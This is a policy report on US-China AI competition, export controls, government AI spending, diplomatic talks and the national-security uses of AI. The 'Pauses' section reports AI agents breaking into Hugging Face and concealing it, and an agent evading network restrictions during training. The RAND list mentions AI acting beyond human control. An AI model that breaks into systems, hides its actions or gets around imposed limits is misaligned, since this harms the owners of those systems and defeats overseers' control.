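The first figure uses the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI finds that every leading model on that index since 2023 has been American. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports the American government's assessment. The British institute's result, from July, concerns cyber tasks, and NDTV reports that the institute's estimate for most of 2025 was six to ten months. The last row includes open-weight models from every country, but Chinese developers make most of the strongest ones.

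Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, came closer to the leading American models than its predecessors had. On the 35 benchmarks for which Moonshot published results, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, but Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). American models still led in November, when Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra held the top two places on Epoch AI's index.

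The lag in months can shrink while the gap in capability stays the same, because American models have recently improved faster than usual. Epoch AI puts the four-month gap between open and closed models at 8 index points. In December 2025 DeepSeek-V3.2 was 7.4 points behind GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released ten days later. At the usual 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take about seven months. SPAR Research (2026) finds that the gap has narrowed substantially since 2023, but that its size varies almost fivefold between metrics.

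### Why a large compute gap can produce a short lag

Much of the puzzle disappears once the compute gap is also expressed in time. Suppose capability depends only on effective compute and both countries know the same methods. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute at the frontier grows 15-fold a year. A country with less compute then trails by

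**lag in years = ln(compute ratio) / ln(annual growth in effective compute).**

For a ratio of 7 to 1, this gives ln 7 / ln 15 years, or about nine months. The table also shows the result if efficiency improves sixfold a year.

| Compute ratio | Lag if efficiency grows 3 times a year | Lag if it grows 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 1 (chips in the two countries) | 9 months | 7 months |
| 25 to 1 (Nvidia's and Huawei's output in 2026) | 14 months | 11 months |
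| 100 to 1 (their output in 2028 with only Chinese memory for Huawei) | 20 months | 16 months |

The measured lag averages seven months, which is close to what a sevenfold shortage of compute would produce. The frontier is moving so fast that even a large shortage sets a developer back by less than a year, so a short lag is weak evidence that compute doesn't matter.

But the calculation uses national totals, and it explains individual training runs less well. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. GPT-5 took about 16 times as much by a speculative estimate, and Grok 4 about 120 times as much. From those ratios, the formula predicts lags of 12 and 21 months. Yet Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed only seven months earlier, and less than 3 points below Grok 4.

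**Efficient design** is one likely reason. Alibaba's Qwen3 has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion of them for each token, which cuts the compute per token by about nine tenths. American developers also use this design, so it doesn't give China a unique advantage. Still, a July 2025 version of Qwen3 scored 145, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released less than two weeks later, scored 140 with almost the same training compute. OpenAI had little reason to put its best methods into a model it was giving away, so the gap may reflect its priorities more than Chinese skill.

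Distillation could produce the same numbers. A developer that trains its model on an American model's answers gets some of the benefit of the original training run without paying for it. American critics accuse Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, against the model owners' wishes. Published methods have a similar effect because they let later developers skip the failed experiments that came before a successful paper. Both make a model look efficient, and training-compute statistics don't show whether that efficiency came from them or from original engineering.

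Either distillation or a shortage of compute could explain why no Chinese model has led Epoch AI's index. A model trained on another model's answers should struggle to surpass it, and a developer with less compute would also be expected to stay behind. Evidence from inside the companies would help separate the two explanations, as would a period in which American developers managed to block distillation. If Chinese progress slowed soon afterwards, distillation would probably have been important.

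**Leaks in the controls** are easier to quantify. Without smuggled chips, China would have had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 instead of nearly 1.9 million. By the formula above, that difference amounts to about two months, or about four at the top of Epoch AI's range for smuggling. Smuggling therefore matters but can't explain most of the discrepancy. Rented compute might explain more, and nobody can rule this out without data from cloud companies.

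**Benchmarks that favour followers** could also make the lag look too short. Developers can prepare for public tests, and easy tests hide differences between the best models. SPAR Research finds that developers report scores about 5 percentage points higher than independent evaluators, but that American and Chinese companies inflate theirs by similar amounts. This rules out a simple difference in honesty as the explanation, though Chinese models could still do worse on work that no benchmark covers.

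Export controls take effect slowly, so the past few years have been an easy test for China. Chips bought before a rule changed keep working for years, and Huawei could draw on stocks of foreign processors and memory until 2026. Most of the evidence comes from a period when these stocks still helped. The effect of the limits on memory and chip-making tools should be clearer in the models of 2027 and 2028.

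### Where DeepSeek feels the shortage

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. When DeepSeek later succeeded with R1, many commentators concluded that the controls had failed. In a more recent leaked transcript, Liang discusses Huawei's systems in detail and compares them with Nvidia's GB300. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* uses the transcript to examine how close China is to training frontier models entirely on domestic hardware. It also examines the delivery company Meituan's claim to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips.

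DeepSeek's buying plans suggest that domestic chips are good enough for inference but not yet the company's choice for training. TechNode (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips at a new site in Inner Mongolia. The chips are meant for serving customers, and the company has no current plans to train on them. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them, because Chinese software is unstable and poorly documented.

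The order would provide about 80,000 H100-equivalents, as many as Horinger has now. It would take half of the roughly 320,000 chips of this type that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. One developer's inference needs can therefore take up a large part of national production.

The chip shortage may hurt China's AI business more than its benchmark scores. A developer can train one good model with a modest share of its chips, but it needs many more to serve millions of users. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI. Low prices and free open-weight models probably explain some of the gap. Lower revenue leaves Chinese companies less money to buy more chips.

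### The case that controls slow China

Supporters of the controls mainly cite the size of China's shortage of computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An H200 has the same arithmetic speed as an H100, so these chips would raise China's stock from about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 to 5 million. By the conversion used above, that increase is worth about four months of progress.

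The Council also says that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it below half of Nvidia's. This looks exaggerated, since a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's 2026 production would be 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times Nvidia's output this year. But the Council is still right that Huawei will remain well behind Nvidia, because no chipmaker could expand that fast and Huawei lacks the memory it would need.

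Controls on manufacturing equipment limit China for longer. Without advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, SMIC can't fit as many transistors into each chip as TSMC can. Epoch AI expects TSMC's chips to remain twice as dense through 2030. Huawei can compensate by using bigger packages or linking more chips together. Its CloudMatrix system connects 384 chips, compared with 72 in an Nvidia rack, but such systems need more chips and power to do the same work.

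### The case that controls speed China's self-sufficiency

Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, argued that shutting American companies out of China would help their Chinese competitors. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that he has called DeepSeek's shift to Huawei a "horrible outcome" for America.

There is evidence for this view. Epoch AI found that after official H20 shipments stopped, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and have begun to train some. Geopolitechs describes three chip factories under construction for Huawei, whose combined output would exceed what SMIC was then producing on comparable lines. Developers who write software for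 Huawei's chips also make them more useful to later customers, so a forced switch could outlast the controls that caused it.

The Washington think tank IFP replies that Beijing would create demand for domestic chips whatever the United States did. In support of this, Beijing restricted both the H20 and the H200 when the United States was willing to sell them. But Beijing's policy may be a response to earlier American controls, from which Chinese buyers learned that their supply could stop at any time. We can't tell from the order of events whether Beijing was following a long-standing industrial policy or reacting to the controls.

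The two arguments partly concern different rules. A ban on finished chips gives Huawei customers, while limits on memory and chip-making tools restrict how many chips it can sell them. Together they can make China more determined to become self-sufficient and still delay its success. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made advanced lithography machines until after 2030, and Huawei's first AI chip with vertically stacked processors is due in 2030. The controls may therefore hurt China most in this decade and help its chip industry most in the next.

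The years to 2028 will be a stricter test of how much compute matters than the years since 2022. If Huawei's output falls to 1% of Nvidia's and the United States cuts off China's access to smuggled and rented chips, China's lag should grow well beyond a year as its existing chips age. If the lag stays near seven months under those conditions, access to other developers' methods and models is a much better substitute for compute than the scaling experiments suggest.

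## What governments have ordered, funded and bought

The AI boom started without much help from governments. Private spending on chips and data centres was already very large in 2024, when the United States had no national plan for AI infrastructure and China had no national AI fund. Governments have since issued many orders and approved many budgets and contracts. Most of these either help private companies build or buy a small share of what those companies produce, and none is large enough to replace private investment.

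### American budgets and contracts

President Biden's national security memorandum on AI, from October 2024, told defence and intelligence agencies to adopt frontier models faster and officials to speed up permits for AI infrastructure. An accompanying framework barred some uses, such as taking people out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. The memorandum came with no new money, which only Congress can provide. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 lists more than 90 policy actions, and most of them remove obstacles for companies rather than pay for anything.

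The Genesis Mission is the closest the United States has to a national AI research programme. In November 2025, Trump ordered the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers, scientific data and AI models into one research platform. Under the order, the work depends on money that Congress has already approved. The department then signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia, so the programme relies heavily on technology that private investors paid for.

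Defence budgets are larger, but little of the money goes to frontier models. The Pentagon asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in the 2026 fiscal year, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft. Its best-known deals with AI laboratories, made in the summer of 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, are worth up to $200 million each. The four deals total at most $800 million, which OpenAI and Anthropic together now earn in about three days. Civilian agencies pay even less, since both companies offered them a year's access for a dollar.

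Military demand does drive one part of the market, venture investment in defence startups. Bego (2026), in *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment*, a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, reports that American and European defence startups raised $7.7 billion of venture capital between January and October 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Bego attributes investors' interest largely to the promise of high government spending and to the war in Ukraine. Most of the money, however, is going into drones and battlefield software.

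The Pentagon wants a lot of control over AI companies, though it is a small customer. In early 2026 it demanded that Anthropic allow any lawful use of its models. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with other defence contractors, and Anthropic sued. Bego cites the dispute as an example of the danger of getting close to the military. But losing favour with the Pentagon evidently didn't stop Anthropic's growth, since its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of the year.

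### Land, power and tax relief

Providing sites and permits costs the federal government less than providing funding. An executive order of July 2025 promised faster federal permits for data centres that need more than 100 megawatts, and the Department of Energy picked four of its own sites for AI projects. These measures help less with grid connections, which depend mainly on grid operators, utilities and state regulators.

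The administration has also asked developers to pay for more of the power system. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* reports that seven large technology companies signed a Ratepayer Protection Pledge in March 2026, promising to cover the cost of the power plants and other infrastructure they need instead of passing it on to households. In July the administration extended the pledge to utilities, state officials and data-centre developers, but it remains voluntary.

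The largest federal contribution may be a tax rule that doesn't appear in any AI budget. Under *bonus depreciation*, a company can deduct the full cost of equipment in the year it starts using it. At the 21% corporate tax rate, $100 billion of servers cuts that year's tax by $21 billion if the company has enough taxable profit. Spreading the deduction evenly over five years would save $4.2 billion in the first year. The $16.8 billion difference is larger than the Pentagon's whole request for autonomous systems. The company gives it back through higher tax bills in later years, but has the cash when it needs to pay for the next data centre.

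### The White House accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The US government has mostly asked developers to limit themselves. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. They agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as designed, and to try to stop their AI tools from hacking other systems, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

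Five days later Trump created a task force to coordinate federal policy. He named it the Super Intelligence Force because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) lists the other members as Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon chief technology officer Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The administration has not disclosed a budget for the force.

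The force has 120 days to recommend what role the federal government should have in regulating AI. That period ends on 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement. At its first meeting, the force asked the president's science advisers to study cybersecurity, biological risks and the control of AI models, according to *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), a report from the conservative outlet RedState.

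The force met the companies again on 3 December and set dates for the accord. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives these milestones:

- **By 31 December 2026**, each company forms an internal team, hires an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announces a process for keeping its models out of systems they shouldn't enter.
- **By 31 January 2027**, each company has minimum standards for its internal controls. It also "will aim" to have an independent committee of its board review its compliance.

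These dates make the accord easier to check, since outsiders can see whether a company has hired an auditor. They can't yet judge how strict the audits will be, because each company sets its own standards. Kupor said the government wouldn't just take the companies' word and that officials could verify compliance and pursue enforcement, MeriTalk reports. He pointed to existing laws on product liability and corporate responsibility. Those laws mostly apply after something has gone wrong, so they give officials little power to stop a risky training run in advance.

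The Justice Department has a separate task force, which National Law Review (2026) reports is to coordinate investigations and lawsuits involving AI and be the department's contact with Clayton's group under an October memorandum. The memorandum lists foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters as the main threats. It also calls for legislative proposals that avoid "burdensome regulation". This suggests the department is more interested in protecting American developers from theft and misuse than in restraining them.

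### What the November elections may change

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, which will give them control of hearings and subpoenas from January. Democratic committee leaders in the House have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Democratic leaders on the tax committees also want to reduce bonus depreciation.

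New laws will be harder to pass than the size of the Democrats' victory suggests. The morning after the vote, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) reported that the party might end up with 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. That would be short of the 60 Senate votes most bills need to get past a filibuster, and of the 67 senators and 290 representatives needed to override a presidential veto if every member votes. The Democrats also disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxes. According to National Law Review, bipartisan bills, such as those on children's safety and chip exports, have the best chance.

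An investment strategist quoted in The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026) expects two years of confrontation and gridlock rather than a reversal of policy. Analysts still expect strong AI capital spending in 2027, according to *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (Revell, 2026).

Local votes could affect construction sooner. Voters passed more than 30 ballot measures restricting data centres, and Hashim quotes a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria could affect about 45% of planned American capacity. The ballot results alone don't justify a figure that high. Twenty-one of the measures that passed were in Ohio, according to the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026), and some only changed zoning or required approval for new sites. Cato favours light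 regulation, but the count is easy to verify. State governments are probably a larger risk to developers. Texas and Georgia, where many data centres are planned, elected Democratic governors, and Hashim expects them to restrain building.

Developers could respond to local opposition by building abroad, and the Cato Institute notes that Google has announced a $15 billion expansion in Malaysia. But American chipmakers have needed a licence to ship advanced chips there since November, so a developer that moves abroad may face a federal limit instead.

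### China's plans and funds

China's central government has aimed its targets more at using AI than at building the most capable models. The State Council's AI Plus plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. The five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 extends AI Plus across the economy and calls for research spending to grow by more than 7% a year. These goals suit a country that is short of chips, since factories and offices can use models that are several months behind the frontier.

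China's state money goes mainly to chipmaking. The latest round of the national chip fund, from 2024, has 344 billion yuan ($47.5 billion). CNAS counts this as about half the fund's total. The same fund helped set up a 60 billion yuan ($8.2 billion) AI fund in January 2025. A state venture capital fund aims to attract another trillion yuan over 20 years, but that sum covers many technologies and includes money from local governments and private investors.

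The state has more influence over AI in China than in the United States, because it also tells companies which chips to buy and pays local governments and state banks to support favoured industries. But Chinese companies pay for much of the computing themselves. In February 2025, Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, which is more than the latest chip fund.

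### From the Gulf to Japan

The Gulf states are mainly investors and landlords. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, joined BlackRock, Microsoft, Nvidia and others in a $40 billion deal for the American company Aligned Data Centers in 2025. The deal bought an existing business, so only part of the money adds capacity. The United Arab Emirates is also developing a campus of up to 5 gigawatts, where OpenAI is due to be an early customer. Saudi Arabia's state-owned company Humain plans nearly 2 gigawatts of data centres by 2030. Both countries need American export licences for their best chips, which limits how independent this capacity can be.

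In February 2025 the European Commission said it would mobilise €200 billion for AI, most of which was to come from companies. The total included a €20 billion fund for gigafactories, which are data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Britain has promised up to £2 billion for public computing by 2030. The IndiaAI Mission has about $1.25 billion over five years, some of which subsidises access to chips for startups and researchers. Japan's plan is worth 10 trillion yen ($65 billion) by the 2030 fiscal year, but it covers semiconductors as well as AI and includes loans and guarantees.

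Bego argues that such programmes, together with defence spending, could split the AI industry into several competing blocs. Bego thinks smaller countries have a better chance of succeeding at applying AI than at developing frontier models. Their budgets also suggest this, since one year of the Indian programme would pay for about a week of OpenAI's computing in 2025.

### Public money and private capital expenditure

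Governments usually announce totals for several years, whereas companies report annual spending, so the table converts the main public programmes to annual averages. The averages for the two Chinese funds and the European fund are based on an assumed five years of spending, but the funds may take longer to spend their money.

| Programme | Total | Average per year | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
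| Four big hyperscalers' capex, 2026 | $720–740 billion | $720–740 billion | other developers, Chinese companies and some leased capacity |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems, 2026 | $13.4 billion | $13.4 billion | classified work, most ordinary software and later budgets |
| US grants for chip factories, from 2022 | $39 billion | $7.8 billion | tax credits and research funding |
| China's chip fund, latest round | $47.5 billion | $9.5 billion | earlier rounds and local subsidies |
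| China's national AI fund | $8.2 billion | $1.6 billion | local AI funds and cheap power |
| Japan's chip and AI plan | $65 billion | $9.3 billion | the private investment it hopes to attract |
| EU gigafactory fund | €20 billion | about $4.6 billion | national programmes |
| UK public computing | £2 billion | about $0.5 billion | defence and privately funded sites |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.25 billion | about $0.3 billion | chip subsidies and state incentives |

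The public programmes add up to about $47 billion a year, or 6% of the capital spending planned by four American companies. Without the three programmes that support chipmaking, the total is about $20 billion. The comparison isn't exact, because the companies' figure includes warehouses and ordinary cloud services, while the Pentagon's money mostly goes to drones. The public spending missing from this total is probably large, especially in China, but even a total five times as high would be only about a third of the companies' capital spending.

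Governments might rescue the boom if investors lost interest, and Bego suggests that strategic competition could press them to keep the market afloat. The four hyperscalers' cash shortfall in the third quarter of 2026 was more than $100 billion at an annual rate, over twice the $47 billion total for all the public programmes in the table. Covering OpenAI's operating loss alone would take most of that $47 billion. Governments have found larger sums in financial crises and wars, so a rescue is possible, but it would need a much larger commitment than these programmes. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said in November 2025 that there would be no federal bailout for AI.

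However, governments can slow development more than their budgets suggest. If moratoria really delayed 45% of planned American capacity, they would affect far more computing power than all of these programmes provide, at almost no cost to the states that imposed them.

### Pauses and calls to slow down

The clearest slowdowns of 2026 came from the developers themselves. In July, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and tried to hide it, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic, which had disclosed break-ins by its own models, paused some riskier training for several weeks.

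In September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training. In response, the company paused other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they had access to tools. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

None of this seems to have changed the long-term trend. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a two-week delay leaves it about 6% lower on any later date than it would otherwise have been. By November OpenAI had a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, near the top of Epoch AI's index. The pauses show that a company will interrupt valuable work after a serious incident, even without a government order, but not that it would stop for long while its competitors carried on.

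Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to address that problem in his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Hindustan Times reports that Sam Altman and Elon Musk backed the call. Bringing in evaluators is the easiest part, because a company can do it alone. A joint slowdown would be harder, because competitors that agree to hold back products can break antitrust law and would probably want the government's consent first.

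Trump has shown no sign of giving it. He dismissed the warnings as the work of "negative forces" and said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". At the Asia-Pacific summit in November he opposed "anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also said "we have to be careful", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Kupor gives the administration's main reason, that America's adversaries would keep advancing if the United States slowed down. Supporters of a slowdown can reply that this is a reason to negotiate with China. Some Democrats want to go further than Amodei, and Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

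### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments have started to talk about AI accidents, but not about the speed of development. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the first round of talks in September, just before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. According to China's account, reported in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the two presidents then agreed to a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The governments later set the next round for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from Taiwan's UDN.

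Bessent said beforehand that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said in a speech that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). These aims are modest, but Chinese and American developers could pursue them without giving up computing power or commercial advantage.

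An incident channel needs more preparation than a phone line. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on. In the United States, the first step would probably need a law like the one Cantwell wants, so the channel's usefulness may depend partly on the new Congress.

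Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called more generally for AI to stay under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained which operations the understanding covers or how anyone would monitor it. The understanding is broader than Biden and Xi's 2024 agreement to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but much vaguer.

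Competition continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department issued its rule on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and Beijing objected. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September summit may have achieved about as much as relations currently allow. He told a panel covered by VOA that cooperation is difficult because China is behind but believes it can catch up. Neither government has announced anything that would limit the size of a training run or the number of chips a developer can install at home.

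## Whether AI capability turns into national power

Governments compete over AI largely because they expect it to make their countries more powerful. Tests can show that a model is good at something an army or spy agency would value. To turn that skill into power, a state also needs equipment, trained people and access to its targets, and its opponents must be unable to respond in time.

### Success rates in simulated cyberattacks

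The clearest measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which builds simulated company networks and records whether a model can take control of them without human help. One simulation, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished it in 2 of 10 attempts. The network had weak defenses and nobody monitoring it, so these spring 2026 results did not show whether models could defeat good security.

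AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two models had. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

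The test was still easier than a real attack on a well-run organisation. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports AISI's caveats that it had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was responding, and a set-up error gave the models more access than intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore doesn't treat the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, but it thinks the newest models could "perhaps likely" compromise some British company networks on their own.

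OpenAI had already given GPT-6 Astra its highest cyber risk rating, Critical, in September. A model qualifies if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal. OpenAI based the rating on benchmarks and expert tests, in which Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system. The company set the threshold and judged its own model, but outside results also point to a large improvement. The security firm Irregular, which worked with OpenAI, found in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

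Defenders can use the same skills. Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox with help from Mythos Preview, and 22 in an earlier version with help from an older model, according to TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security*. Two British government pilot schemes have used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Whether a country gains or loses from better models therefore depends partly on how fast its organisations repair their systems.

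Successful cyberattacks don't necessarily win wars either. Russia disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before it invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and its army still failed to take Kyiv.

### Biology, espionage and military use

Evidence from biology is weaker. In the summer of 2025 a randomised trial tested whether AI helped 153 novices with laboratory tasks relevant to making a virus. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2% of those with AI models (about four people) completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet (about five). The trial found no significant benefit on this main measure. The AI group did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks, and a later analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial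 therefore can't rule out a substantial benefit, and the models of late 2026 are much more capable than those tested.

Spies are already using frontier models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations. The model did 80–90% of the work, but only a few break-ins succeeded, and its reports sometimes included passwords that didn't work. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese operators used autonomous tools against several government bodies in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, and its account is second-hand.

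The NCSC expects an AI-powered attack on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years and considers China the best-placed state to carry one out. But its chief executive, Richard Horne, expects attackers to exploit old weaknesses on a larger scale rather than invent new methods (The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years*).

The best-documented military gain is in staff time. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University found in *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024) that a US Army corps using the Maven targeting system could match the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The finding came from exercises and covered only targeting, so it doesn't show that the corps would win more battles. Maven also relied mainly on image recognition and data software, which need far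 less compute than frontier models.

Frontier models have since been used in real operations, but few details are public. The Wall Street Journal reported that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but did not report what difference it made. In Ukraine, cheap drones and digital networks have changed the war by making large weapons more vulnerable, but they have not given either side a quick victory. Their effect depends more on mass production than on having the best language model.

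### How a lead could become decisive

Some writers expect much larger effects. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024), for example, argues that even a short lead in very advanced AI could let one country dominate the rest. The argument has four premises:

1. One country's developers reach a critical level of capability first, probably because they have more compute.
2. Their lead lasts long enough for the state to use it.
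3. The state can turn the models into weapons, better plans or economic strength in that time.
4. The result overcomes rivals' defences, including their nuclear weapons.

The United States is well placed to get there first, but at the current pace its lead would be short, since Chinese models trail by about seven months on average. If recursive self-improvement made American progress ten times as fast, a seven-month lead would equal almost six years of progress at the current pace. China might start the same acceleration seven months later and still be far behind in capability when it mattered. The argument depends heavily on whether AI can speed up AI research, which the economic evidence doesn't settle.

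Turning AI models into national power may take longer than building them. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, and the interviewees often named adoption as the deciding factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. American AI chips can already produce several times as much text in a day as all the books ever written contain, yet Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that this hasn't changed the foundations of national power. Although new software can reach an army in hours, new missiles still have to be tested and built in factories.

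They also describe how a small difference in capability could have a sudden effect. Suppose a plan for moving supplies looks good for its first eight steps but fails at the tenth. A commander whose AI can look only eight steps ahead will accept it, while an opponent who can look twelve steps ahead can set it up as a trap. Real campaigns are less predictable, and bad information may spoil a plan long before its tenth step.

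Nuclear weapons are the hardest obstacle to dominance. As an illustration rather than a forecast, Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes research on undersea sensors ten times as fast. By 2040 scientists would have made as much progress as they would have made in a century at the old rate, which could expose the submarines that countries rely on to retaliate after a nuclear attack. An attacker would still have to build the sensors and install them across oceans, while its rivals could improve their submarines.

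An attacker would also need near-perfect results. If a rival has four submarines at sea and the attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all four is only 66%, assuming the outcomes are independent. One surviving submarine could destroy several cities. A state could therefore have far better AI than a nuclear rival and still be unable to coerce it on matters the rival considers vital.

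### RAND's five national security problems

Dominance is only one of the ways in which advanced AI could affect security. Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of the research organisation RAND set out five in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025):

- **Wonder weapons.** A country might gain a decisive military advantage from a sudden breakthrough, such as a cyberattack that disables an opponent's ability to retaliate. Zero Energy makes strong cyber capability more plausible, but a company network is a much easier target than a nuclear command system.
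- **Systemic shifts in power.** AI might change the balance more gradually, through productivity, military organisation or control of information.
- **Non-experts with weapons of mass destruction.** AI might give individuals or small groups knowledge that only specialists have now. The biology trial tested an early part of this concern.
- **Artificial entities with agency.** AI systems might act in ways that people can't control. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was a limited example.
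- **Instability.** Countries might take dangerous risks because they fear what a rival's AI could do, even if the fear is mistaken.

Wonder weapons and systemic shifts could make one country stronger at another's expense. Weapons in the hands of non-experts, or AI systems outside human control, would threaten every country, including the one with the best models. Leaders' belief in a decisive advantage can be enough to cause instability, even if the belief is wrong.

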